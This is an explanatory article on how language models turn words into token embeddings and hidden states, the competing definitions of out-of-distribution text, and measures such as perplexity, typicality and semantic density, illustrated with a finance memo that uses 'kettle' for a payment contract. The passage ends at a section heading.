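# Out-of-distribution text for language models, and what happens when common words take on specialised meanings

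## How a language model turns words into vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the words "so long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and very little to "wasn't". Developers train the network to do this on enormous amounts of text, over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

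With that much training text, it is hard to tell which inputs a model is unprepared for. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data, but they have to specify what kind of difference they mean. One case that is hard to classify is a text made up of ordinary words, one of which has a specialised meaning.

Suppose a company's finance department circulates a 500-token memo that uses "kettle" thirty times for a kind of payment contract, in which the customer pays a lump sum in advance and the supplier draws on it for ninety days. A typical sentence is "Each kettle lapses at the end of the quarter unless finance renews it." One version of the memo defines the word in its first line, and another leaves the reader to work it out. Suppose also that nobody else has ever used "kettle" this way. If someone pastes the memo into a language model, is that input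 outside the model's training distribution? And does the vector that represents "kettle" inside the model move?

Most of the confusion about word vectors comes from people using "embedding" for two different vectors, one of which cannot change when a common word takes on a specialised meaning.

### From text to token embeddings

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an index number. Most common English words become a single token, often with the preceding space attached. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

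Tokens also don't always match English words one to one. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, points out that many tokenizers give a word one token when a space precedes it and another when none does, so "kettle" at the start of a text and "kettle" in mid-sentence may have different index numbers. Some words have no token of their own. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, had to drop 59 of the 360 survey-rated words they started with because they were not single tokens. This section treats "kettle" as one token, but the same account would apply to each piece if it were two.

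A tokenizer can always fall back on smaller pieces, down to single letters, so a text can never contain a token missing from the model's vocabulary, as the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* notes. The model's vocabulary therefore includes every token in the memo, and anything unfamiliar about the memo must come from something else. This would be true even if finance had coined a nonsense word for its contracts, because the tokenizer would split the word into known pieces, though in an unusual order.

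Next comes a lookup. The model stores a table, the embedding matrix $E$, with one row for each of the $|V|$ tokens in its vocabulary and $d$ numbers in each row. The row for a token is its token embedding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their book, give "thanks for all the" the index numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model simply fetches those four rows. The neighbouring words play no part in this. "Kettle" in a tea recipe and "kettle" in the finance memo fetch the same row, number for number. (The model also needs to know where each token stands. Some designs add a second vector for the position, and others bring position in later, during attention. Neither changes the row in the table.)

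The row already holds a fair amount of a word's everyday meaning before the model has processed any context. Kozlowski and colleagues studied the tables of Gemma-3, a family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between the two vectors in each pair to get a direction in the space. They then measured how far the vector for each of their 301 remaining words pointed along that direction. The results correlated with human ratings of the same words at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The row for "kettle" presumably reflects the word's association with water and steam.

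Kozlowski and colleagues also edited the table directly. They pushed the vector for a word in some direction by 35% of its own length, then asked the model about the word. In their illustration, pushing "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Editing a token embedding can therefore change the model's answers, but a memo given to the model as input cannot make such an edit. As the researchers put it, the table consists of "*weights*, not activations", and what it encodes does not depend on the input text.

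### From token embeddings to hidden states

After the lookup, the model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 in the largest version of GPT-3 and more in some later ones. The vector at a given position after a given layer is the token's hidden state there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ computes

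$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where the first addition comes from attention (MHA stands for multi-head attention) and the second from a feed-forward network.

Attention carries information from one position to another. For the token at position $i$, an attention head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$ itself, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

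$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the query from "kettle" matches the key from "contract" six tokens earlier, a large share of the value from "contract" goes into the hidden state of "kettle". Each layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a further matrix maps their joined output back to $d$ numbers.

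The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, including the information attention has added to it. The words "contract" and "lapses" can therefore influence the vector for "kettle" only through attention.

The condition $j \le i$ means that a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the next words might be "was too tired" or "was too wide". At "it", the text hasn't yet settled whether the word refers to the chicken or the road, and the hidden state may reflect both possibilities. In the version of the memo without a definition, the hidden state of the first "kettle" can depend only on itself and the text before it, while that of the thirtieth can also depend on twenty-nine earlier uses and their sentences. A definition in the memo's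 last line would not change the hidden state of any "kettle" above it.

Applying the layer formula again and again, from the top of the stack down to the lookup, gives

$$h_L = E[\text{kettle}] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}\right)$$

Leaving out position vectors, a token's hidden state is its token embedding, which is the same in every prompt, plus a sum of terms that depend on the text so far. The claim that "the embedding moves" is therefore false if "embedding" means the token embedding, but can be true if it means the hidden state.

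Ranjan cites a 2019 finding by Ethayarajh that a fixed vector per word explains less than 5% of the variance in the hidden states of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. This suggests that context can do much more than slightly adjust a fixed meaning, but the figure may not apply to current models, because BERT is old and uses the text to the right of a word as well as to the left. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* says that the additive form of the update ensures that information is preserved from layer to layer. That seems a little strong, since a layer can add a vector that cancels part of what was there.

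The hidden states of "kettle" will differ between almost any two texts, including two recipes for tea, so a difference alone doesn't show that the memo gave the word a new sense. The useful measurements are how far the hidden state moves compared with its ordinary variation, and in which direction.

A token's vector also represents different things in different layers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the hidden state in the early layers represents the current token, but in the highest layers it usually represents the next one, because the model has to predict it. In those layers, the vector for "kettle" may therefore carry less information about kettles than about whether "lapses" or "whistles" comes next.

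That prediction is the last step. The model normalises the final hidden state (an operation called layer norm, LN), multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ with one row per token, and applies softmax to the scores:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Many models reuse the embedding matrix to score possible next tokens. In such a model, the score for "kettle" is the dot product of its stored row with the normalised hidden state at the preceding position. The row stays fixed here too, so if "kettle" becomes a more likely next word as the memo goes on, it is because the hidden states before it have changed in a way that raises its score relative to the other tokens.

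### Training changes the table, use does not

The numbers in the table come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast collection of text, and after each error the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more probable. Those weights include the embedding matrix, so a word's row comes to reflect the contexts in which the word appears. For "kettle", those are probably mostly passages about kitchens.

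Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages of training for current models. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment trains it towards responses that people (or other models) ranked higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. All three are fine-tuning in the broad sense of any further training of a pretrained model, and all three change the model's weights. A company that fine-tuned a model on ten years of its own memos could well shift the row for "kettle", unless its engineers froze the table. The shift would then affect every later prompt containing the word, including prompts that use it in its ordinary sense.

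Use, or inference, is different. The weights stay as they are. The model processes the prompt, produces a probability distribution, selects a token, appends it and repeats. Models do pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt, and researchers call this in-context learning, but Jurafsky and Martin are explicit that "what changes is just the context and the activations in the network". Once the conversation ends, whatever the model had picked up from it is gone. The finance department would have to supply its memo again the next day. (The developer might train a later model on the conversation, but that is training again.)

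"Embedding" has a third use, in the text-embedding models that companies sell, mainly for search. These models take a whole input and return a single vector for it. That vector depends on everything in the input, so it behaves more like a hidden state than like a row in a table. Ranjan tested seven of these models on single words, checking whether the similarity between two words' vectors matched human judgments on a standard set of 999 word pairs. For one model, voyage-3, the correlation was −0.07 when the input was the bare word and 0.587 when the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:" came first. Ranjan suggests that isolated words may be out-of-distribution for models trained on sentences, which would make even a very common word an unusual input when it appears alone. He did not test this explanation separately from the others he offers.

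### Measuring movement and surprise

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Suppose each vector had two numbers, instead of the hundreds or thousands in a real model, and the hidden states at some layer were $(4, 3)$ for "kettle" in a recipe, $(0, 5)$ for "kettle" in the memo and $(-3, 4)$ for "contract" in the memo. The two "kettle" vectors have a cosine similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. The similarity between "kettle" and "contract" is 0.8 when "kettle" comes from the memo and 0 when it comes from the recipe. A researcher who found this pattern in a real model, over many texts, would have some reason to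 say that the memo had moved the hidden state of "kettle" towards that of "contract".

Cosine similarity describes the inside of the model. Surprisal describes its predictions. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/256 has 8. The probability of a whole text, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Surprisals therefore add up along the text. Perplexity takes their average over $N$ tokens and undoes the logarithm:

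$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s(x_t)}$$

*N-gram Language Models* has the equivalent definition of one over the probability of the text, to the power $1/N$. (With natural logarithms one raises $e$ to the average instead, and the perplexity comes out the same.) Here is the calculation for the three tokens "the kettle lapses", once at the start of the memo and once near its end, with invented probabilities:

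| Token | Probability at the start | Surprisal | Probability near the end | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| kettle | 1/64 | 6 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| lapses | 1/256 | 8 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Average | | 5 bits | | 2 bits |
| Perplexity | | 32 | | 4 |

A perplexity of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Context generally lowers perplexity. The same chapter reports a test on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, using simple models that count word sequences. A model that ignored the preceding words had a perplexity of 962, one that used one preceding word had 170, and one that used two had 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, so it is of little use to compare the memo's perplexity under one company's model with its perplexity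 under another's.

Because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, it can also hide a model's difficulty with a particular word. Suppose that each of the thirty uses of "kettle" has 10 bits more surprisal than an ordinary word would have had in its place. Spread over 500 tokens, that is 0.6 bits per token, which raises the memo's perplexity by about half. If only the first three uses are surprising, because the model comes to expect the word after that, the increase is about 4%, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between memos. Measuring the surprisal of each "kettle" separately avoids this problem, but low surprisal does not show that the model has picked up the specialised meaning. A model can come to expect a word merely because it keeps recurring, for example through induction circuits (attention heads that continue earlier patterns), so it may still treat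 the thirtieth "kettle" as a container for boiling water.

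## What counts as out-of-distribution text

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) comes from research on classifiers, where its meaning is fairly clear. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Researchers treat those examples as draws from a probability distribution, and inputs from a different distribution are OOD. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of an airplane is OOD, and neither class is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may still answer confidently, because its training covered only what separates cats from dogs.

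Even for classifiers, calling data out-of-distribution (OOD) requires specifying which distribution and what kind of difference is meant. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the distribution to be defined for each application, and notes that most researchers mean new classes. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think the loose usage is risky because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their result holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data and offer a template for stating which shifts a study covers.

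### Background shift and semantic shift

For text, the best-known attempt to be precise is from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They suppose that any representation $\phi(x)$ of an input $x$ splits into semantic features and background features, which vary independently:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\, \phi_b(x)], \qquad p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\, p(\phi_b(x))$$

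The label $y$ decides which features are which. Background features have the same distribution whatever the label, and semantic features don't:

$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

A background shift is a change mainly in $\phi_b$, and a semantic shift is a change mainly in $\phi_s$. Suppose a classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDB is given book reviews from GoodReads. Words such as "best" and "beautifully" still signal a positive review, but "book" replaces "movie", so this is a background shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because none of the classes the system was trained on covers it. The distinction matters in practice because the detection methods that Arora and colleagues tested did well on one kind of shift and worse on the other.

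All of this depends on having a label. If the task were to tell film reviews from book reviews, "movie" would be a semantic feature and "beautifully" would probably be background. A language model's label is the next token. Almost everything about a text, including its topic, formality and spelling, helps predict that token, so hardly any features count as background. The next token also can't belong to a new class, since it always comes from the model's vocabulary.

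The split becomes usable again if the model has a fixed job, such as sorting a company's memos into urgent and routine. Memos from a newly opened office might then show a background shift. The finance memo about kettles still fits badly, because the word is familiar and the classes are the same, but the connection between the word and the right answer has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls this concept drift and gives the example of a word that used to signal negative sentiment and becomes slang for something good. It also lists highly specialised jargon among the severe shifts that can make a language model's performance drop abruptly.

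Arora and colleagues also exclude inputs meant for a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. That was reasonable for a sentiment classifier in 2021, but people use chatbots for many kinds of tasks, so for current models the exclusion leaves out much of the problem.

There is also no single training distribution to compare an input with. The finance memo probably resembles much of a chatbot's pretraining data but little of the data from the later stages of training, known together as post-training. In reinforcement learning the model generates the text it learns from, so the distribution moves as the model changes. The distribution also moves after release. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a loop in which a model's outputs influence its users, the users adapt their prompts, and automated evaluators shape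 later training data.

### Why a new string is not enough

Almost every paragraph anyone writes is missing from a model's training data, so absence from that data is too broad a test for OOD text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes $50{,}257^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible strings of 20 tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly $10^{13}$ of them at most. Nearly all the others are gibberish, but if a model's perplexity on ordinary prose is 10, there are still something like $10^{20}$ plausible strings of that length, about ten million times as many as the training set could hold.

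The definition also confuses a distribution with a sample from it. Fifty rolls of a die will almost certainly produce a sequence that nobody has rolled before, even though the rolls come from the same distribution as always. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make a related point about images in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In a space with very many dimensions, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images enclose, so only the training data are indisputably in-distribution.

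If OOD included every new string, the term wouldn't be much use as a warning, because models often handle new strings well. For example, one prompt defined a "fnurzle" as a round, pink, noisy, corrugated, sparkly glass object 2.5 inches across, and asked what would happen if someone standing in a living room let go of one. This text is very unlikely to have appeared in any training set, but a language model answered that the fnurzle would probably shatter, perhaps noisily, and that the pieces might scatter or roll.

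### Low probability, and what is typical

A better candidate definition is that a text is OOD if the model assigns it low probability. A text's probability shrinks with every added token, so in practice this means high average surprisal per token. Before post-training, the model's probabilities estimate how often such text occurs in the pretraining data. Post-training adjusts them towards good replies, which makes it hard to say what population of texts they describe.

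Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show with a small example that even a perfect model can rate out-of-distribution data as more likely, on average, than its training data. If the training data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a perfect model's log density at $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/2$. Suppose the new data come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of $x^2$ is 1 for the training data and 0.01 for the new data, so the model gives the new data a log density that is higher by 0.495 on average.

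This also happens outside toy examples. Zhang and Wischik discuss a model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on. Zhang and Wischik conclude that low density is good evidence that an input is an outlier, but doesn't settle whether the input came from a different distribution. Settling that requires specifying the other distribution and comparing how likely the input is under each.

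The typical set is meant to deal with inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. It needs one more quantity, the entropy of a prediction, which is the surprisal to expect on average if the model's probabilities are right:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{y} p_t(y) \log_2 p_t(y)$$

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, call a string of $N$ tokens typical for a model if its average surprisal is within some small $\epsilon$ of the average entropy of the predictions along the way:

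$$\left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s(x_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(p_t) \right| < \epsilon$$

They prove that, as a text generated by the model gets longer, the probability that it falls outside this set goes to zero, however small $\epsilon$ is. The surprisal at each step may be above or below its expected value, but the difference is zero on average given the preceding text, so the differences tend to cancel over a long text. The proof requires an upper limit on surprisal, which exists if every token the model can produce has a probability above some floor, such as $10^{-10}$. They also show that typical texts make up a vanishingly small share of all grammatically correct ones.

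The most probable text can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Its average surprisal is 0.15 bits per flip, while the coin's entropy is 0.47 bits per flip. Almost every sequence that comes up has around 90 heads, because there are so many ways to place ten tails. Similarly, text made by always choosing the most probable word is unlike ordinary writing, which contains a mild surprise every few words.

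Typicality is a flawed definition of OOD because it describes what the model writes after its last stage of training. Human writing differs from the model's in perplexity, and many tools for detecting AI-generated text rely on this difference. An ordinary memo written by a human might therefore count as atypical. Typicality is also an average, like perplexity, so it can miss a single odd word.

### Regions that training left empty

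Another way to define OOD text is by its effect on a model's hidden states. The hidden states for training text occupy only part of the space available to them, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) treats an input as OOD if it pushes them out of that part. To test this view, the researchers needed inputs that were indisputably OOD, which is hard to ensure with a large pretrained model. So they trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, which would make inputs with typos OOD. Each letter was its own token, so a typo could not change how a word split into pieces.

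They then put typos into new stories and described the resulting hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The number of directions needed rose almost linearly with the share of words that had typos. When every word had one, the increase reached nearly 30% in one layer.

This definition depends on which hidden states count as normal. For the small model, these came from its entire training set. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the hidden states from a large collection of chatbot conversations. An input that looks strange by that standard is strange for a chat but might be ordinary in the pretraining data.

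Earlier experiments, in mwatkins's *Mapping the semantic void* (December 2023), tested inputs that no text can produce. They used GPT-J, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and token embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. mwatkins made up vectors that belonged to no token, which he called "nokens", put them into the model's input table one at a time, and asked the model to complete "A typical definition of [noken] is". He sampled 100 nokens at each of 112 distances from the average token embedding, from about 0.02 to about 22,000. Most real tokens are at a distance of about 1.

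The completions were fluent and strangely repetitive. At the average, the model defined the noken as "a person who is not a member of a group". Near distance 1, the definitions mostly described people who were members of groups. Between roughly 2 and 200, many described small, round or pointed objects, or holes. Beyond 500, nearly all described groups again, united by some common characteristic.

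mwatkins first described the real tokens as lying where two spherical shells intersect. Commenters replied that any cloud of normally distributed points in so many dimensions looks like a thin shell from wherever one measures, so the shells revealed nothing special about GPT-J. One commenter also noted that the model rescales every vector before using it, which removes much of what distance from the origin might have meant. mwatkins then found that the prompt with nothing at all between the quotation marks produced "A person who is a member of a group." He took this as a reason to doubt that rescaling was behind the vague definitions. It also suggests that the model was falling back on a bland default for that prompt. Changing the prompt to "According to the dictionary" changed the default, and close to the average embedding about 90% of the definitions became "to be" or "to become".

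These inputs are as far outside the training data as an input can be, yet the model still produced grammatical definitions, so fluent output is weak evidence that an input is familiar. Text can't contain a noken, but it can contain something close to one. Unlike "kettle", a few tokens in the vocabulary, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", hardly ever occurred in the training data. GPT-3 often could not repeat these tokens when asked, and it defined some of them with the same phrases about groups. The usual explanation is that their embeddings stayed near their random starting values.

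### Unfamiliar combinations and unfamiliar tasks

Perhaps a text is OOD if it combines familiar parts in a way that training never did. This could refer to the pretraining corpus or to a fine-tuning set, whichever is supposed to have taught the combination. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, turn the idea into a score for artificial tasks in which a model applies operations to strings of letters. With the notation simplified, it is

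$$T = \alpha\, n_{\text{letters}} + \beta\, n_{\text{operations}} + \gamma\, c$$

where $n_{\text{letters}}$ is the number of letters in positions where training never had them, $n_{\text{operations}}$ is the number of operations that training lacked, and $c$ is 1 if the whole sequence of operations is new and 0 otherwise. The weights are positive numbers.

The score works because somebody built the tasks from a list of parts, but English has no such list. The parts could be words, phrases, or pairs of a word and a meaning, and the finer the division, the larger the share of ordinary text that counts as a new combination. For example, "the kettle lapses" is a new combination of words, but its pattern of a noun followed by a verb is common in the corpus.

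A familiar text can also come with an unfamiliar task. This definition mostly concerns post-training, when a chatbot learns what people want done with a text. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or a hidden assumption changes. Summarising the finance memo, for example, is a very common task, while rewriting it so that every sentence about kettles is false but still legally binding would be a stranger one.

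### Defining it by failure

In informal discussion, people often call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unusual in some way and leads the model to an unreasonable answer. They tend to reason that because the model normally answers sensibly, a prompt it answered absurdly must have been OOD.

If out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are defined as those a model fails on, then explaining a failure by saying the input was OOD is circular. The definition also means that no experiment could show a model doing well on OOD text, and that an ordinary sum would count as OOD whenever a model got it wrong.

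Guérin and colleagues avoid the circle by giving failure its own name. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and they call everything else out-of-model-scope. An input can then be OOD and within scope, or in-distribution and out of scope. They illustrate this with an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of unaltered test images. When they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious point in that series where the images become OOD. After the first step the classifier still gets four in five right, and it made some mistakes before anybody touched the brightness. If the aim is to catch errors, they argue, one should test a monitor on errors directly.

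Separating the two ideas lets us ask how well one predicts the other, which the circular version rules out, but somebody has to supply the correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* even counts the scoring rule as part of a language model's evaluation distribution. That seems right for the kettle memo. A model could answer "When does a kettle lapse?" by copying from the page, but it would need the specialised sense of "kettle" to answer "Who is owed money if a kettle lapses early?" The memo could therefore be within the model's scope for the first question and outside it for the second.

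### Four inputs, six definitions

The definitions can be compared on four texts: the fnurzle prompt, the word "transom" repeated 1,700 times with a question mark at the end, a string of randomly drawn tokens, and the kettle memo. The verdicts below follow from the definitions and plausible assumptions about current models, not from measurements.

| An input is OOD if... | Fnurzle prompt | "Transom" 1,700 times | Random tokens | Kettle memo |
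|---|---|---|---|---|
| it has low probability per token | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| it is outside the typical set | Probably not | Depends on the version | Yes | Probably not |
| its hidden states are in an empty region | Unknown | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
| it combines familiar parts in a new way | Yes | Only if length counts | Yes | Yes |
| its task is unlike those in training | No | Yes, if it has a task | Yes, if it has a task | No, for a summary |
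| the model fails on it | No | No agreed right answer | No agreed right answer | Depends on the question |

Random tokens are easy to recognise as out-of-distribution. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,257, a model's average surprisal is at least 15.6 bits per token whatever it predicts, compared with 3.3 bits for prose with a perplexity of 10.

The definitions classify the repeated word differently. After a few dozen repetitions a model will probably be almost certain that another "transom" is coming. If it gives that a probability of 0.99, the surprisal is about 0.015 bits, so by probability alone the text is extremely normal. Typicality was supposed to catch such cases, and it does if the surprisal is compared with a fixed average for prose of, say, 3 bits. But Mudireddy and colleagues compare it with the entropy of the model's predictions on the same string.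 That entropy would also be small, perhaps 0.2 bits, so with a tolerance of half a bit the string would pass as typical.

The fnurzle prompt and the kettle memo are classified almost identically under the six definitions, and the only definition that clearly makes them out-of-distribution does the same for most new paragraphs. None of the six captures one difference between them. If a model ignored the prompt's definition of "fnurzle", it would have little to fall back on, because the word has no established meaning. A model that ignores the memo's definition of "kettle" can fall back on the ordinary meaning, familiar from recipes, and might go wrong without anything in the text looking unusual.

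### Whether distance from the training data predicts error

OOD is useful as a warning only if inputs further from the training data produce more errors. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models learned to solve small puzzles by chain of thought, writing out the intermediate steps before the answer. One operation, F1, replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end. When asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY and then CCYN.

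They then tested the models on sequences of operations at increasing distances from those in training. The second column gives their novelty score for each test.

| Operations in the test | Score | Working and answer both right | Edit distance from the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as in training | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Both familiar, but in a new pairing | $\gamma$ | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One familiar, one new | $\beta + \gamma$ | 0% | 0.17 |
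| Both new | $2\beta + \gamma$ | 0% | 0.30 |

Edit distance measures how much of the output one would have to change to correct it, and it rises with the score as expected. Exact correctness collapses as soon as the pairing is new, rather than changing gradually. Length had a similar effect, and models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five.

The detailed results vary more than the table shows. When the training data contained every pairing except F1 followed by F1, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. When they had seen only F1 followed by F2 and the test reversed the order, they always gave the right answer, even though their working was always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could reach the right answer by repeating the procedure they knew. With a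 third operation, which reverses the string, the share of right answers on new pairings ranged from 0% to about 10%. All these tests have a novelty score of $\gamma$, yet the share of right answers ranges from 0% to 100%. Distance in this sense clearly matters, but it doesn't determine how well a model will do.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They measure the discrepancy between training and test distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes:

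$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

If the loss on any example is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected loss on the test distribution satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B \cdot \text{TV}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. This is a ceiling. It allows errors to grow with distance and doesn't require them to. It also can't account for the table above, because the last three tests share no sequence of operations with their training data, which makes the total variation 1 in every one of them. The right-hand side is then at least $2B$, and the loss could never exceed $B$ in the first place.

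It is uncertain how far the result extends to models trained on most of the web. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the puzzles, though both are small by 2026 standards. They also found that a model quickly generalised to the missing operations when these were added as only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Web text contains many passages that introduce a term and then use it, which may be why fnurzles cause no trouble. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure the distance for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

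Suresh and colleagues tested larger models, with typos as the measure of distance, by adding them to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points at 5% and only 6 more at 75%, so here too much of the drop came with the first small change. Because typos are common on the web, a question with one misspelled word in twenty is scarcely OOD for these models if judged by rarity, but it still lowered their accuracy.

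Neither experiment tested a word whose established meaning competed with a new one. The letters in the puzzles had no prior meaning, and a typo doesn't change the intended word. Under the novelty score, the kettle memo's words and grammar would count as fully familiar, but pairing "kettle" with contracts would incur a penalty. The penalty would be just as large for "voucher" or "retainer", though a model would presumably find these much easier to reinterpret because their everyday senses are already close to a prepaid contract.

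## What "semantic density" can mean for a common word

Researchers use "semantic density" in at least four ways. It can mean how similar a word's contexts are to one another, how many other words are close to it in meaning, how much meaning a discipline has packed into it, or how much confidence a model's answer deserves. The last sense doesn't describe words, and a word can be dense in one of the other three senses but not in another. The claim that the finance memo raises the semantic density of "kettle", and that this moves the word's embedding, is therefore ambiguous without a definition of the term.

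### How alike a word's contexts are

Sagi, Kaufmann and Clark (2009), in *Semantic Density Analysis*, compared word meanings across time by looking at how tightly a word's contexts cluster. Each occurrence of the word gets a context vector, which describes the text around it. If the word occurs $n$ times, with context vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$, its density is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

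$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(c_i, c_j)$$

Suppose three recipes use "kettle" in contexts with the vectors $(4, 3)$, $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$. The three pairs have cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, so the density, which is their average, is 0.79. If a use from the finance memo with the vector $(0, 5)$ replaces $(3, 4)$, the similarities become 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and the density drops to 0.47 because the finance use is less similar to the other two.

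A specialised sense can therefore raise or lower density, depending on the texts included. In the memo, all thirty uses of "kettle" appear among mentions of customers, quarters and renewals, so the density is probably high. Adding those uses to a collection of recipes would lower the collection's density.

Density also tells us nothing about where the contexts are. If we turn the three recipe vectors through a right angle, we get $(-3, 4)$, $(-4, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$. Each vector has moved a long way, but every pair has the same cosine similarity as before, and the density is still 0.79. More generally, if we scale every context vector to length 1 and call the average of the results $\bar{u}$, then

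$$\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (n-1)D}{n}$$

The density determines the length of the average vector but not its direction. A word could change its meaning completely without any change in density, so density is a poor measure of movement. It can't cause movement either, because it only summarises the vectors, so if "kettle" moves, the cause must be something in the text.

### What else affects the number

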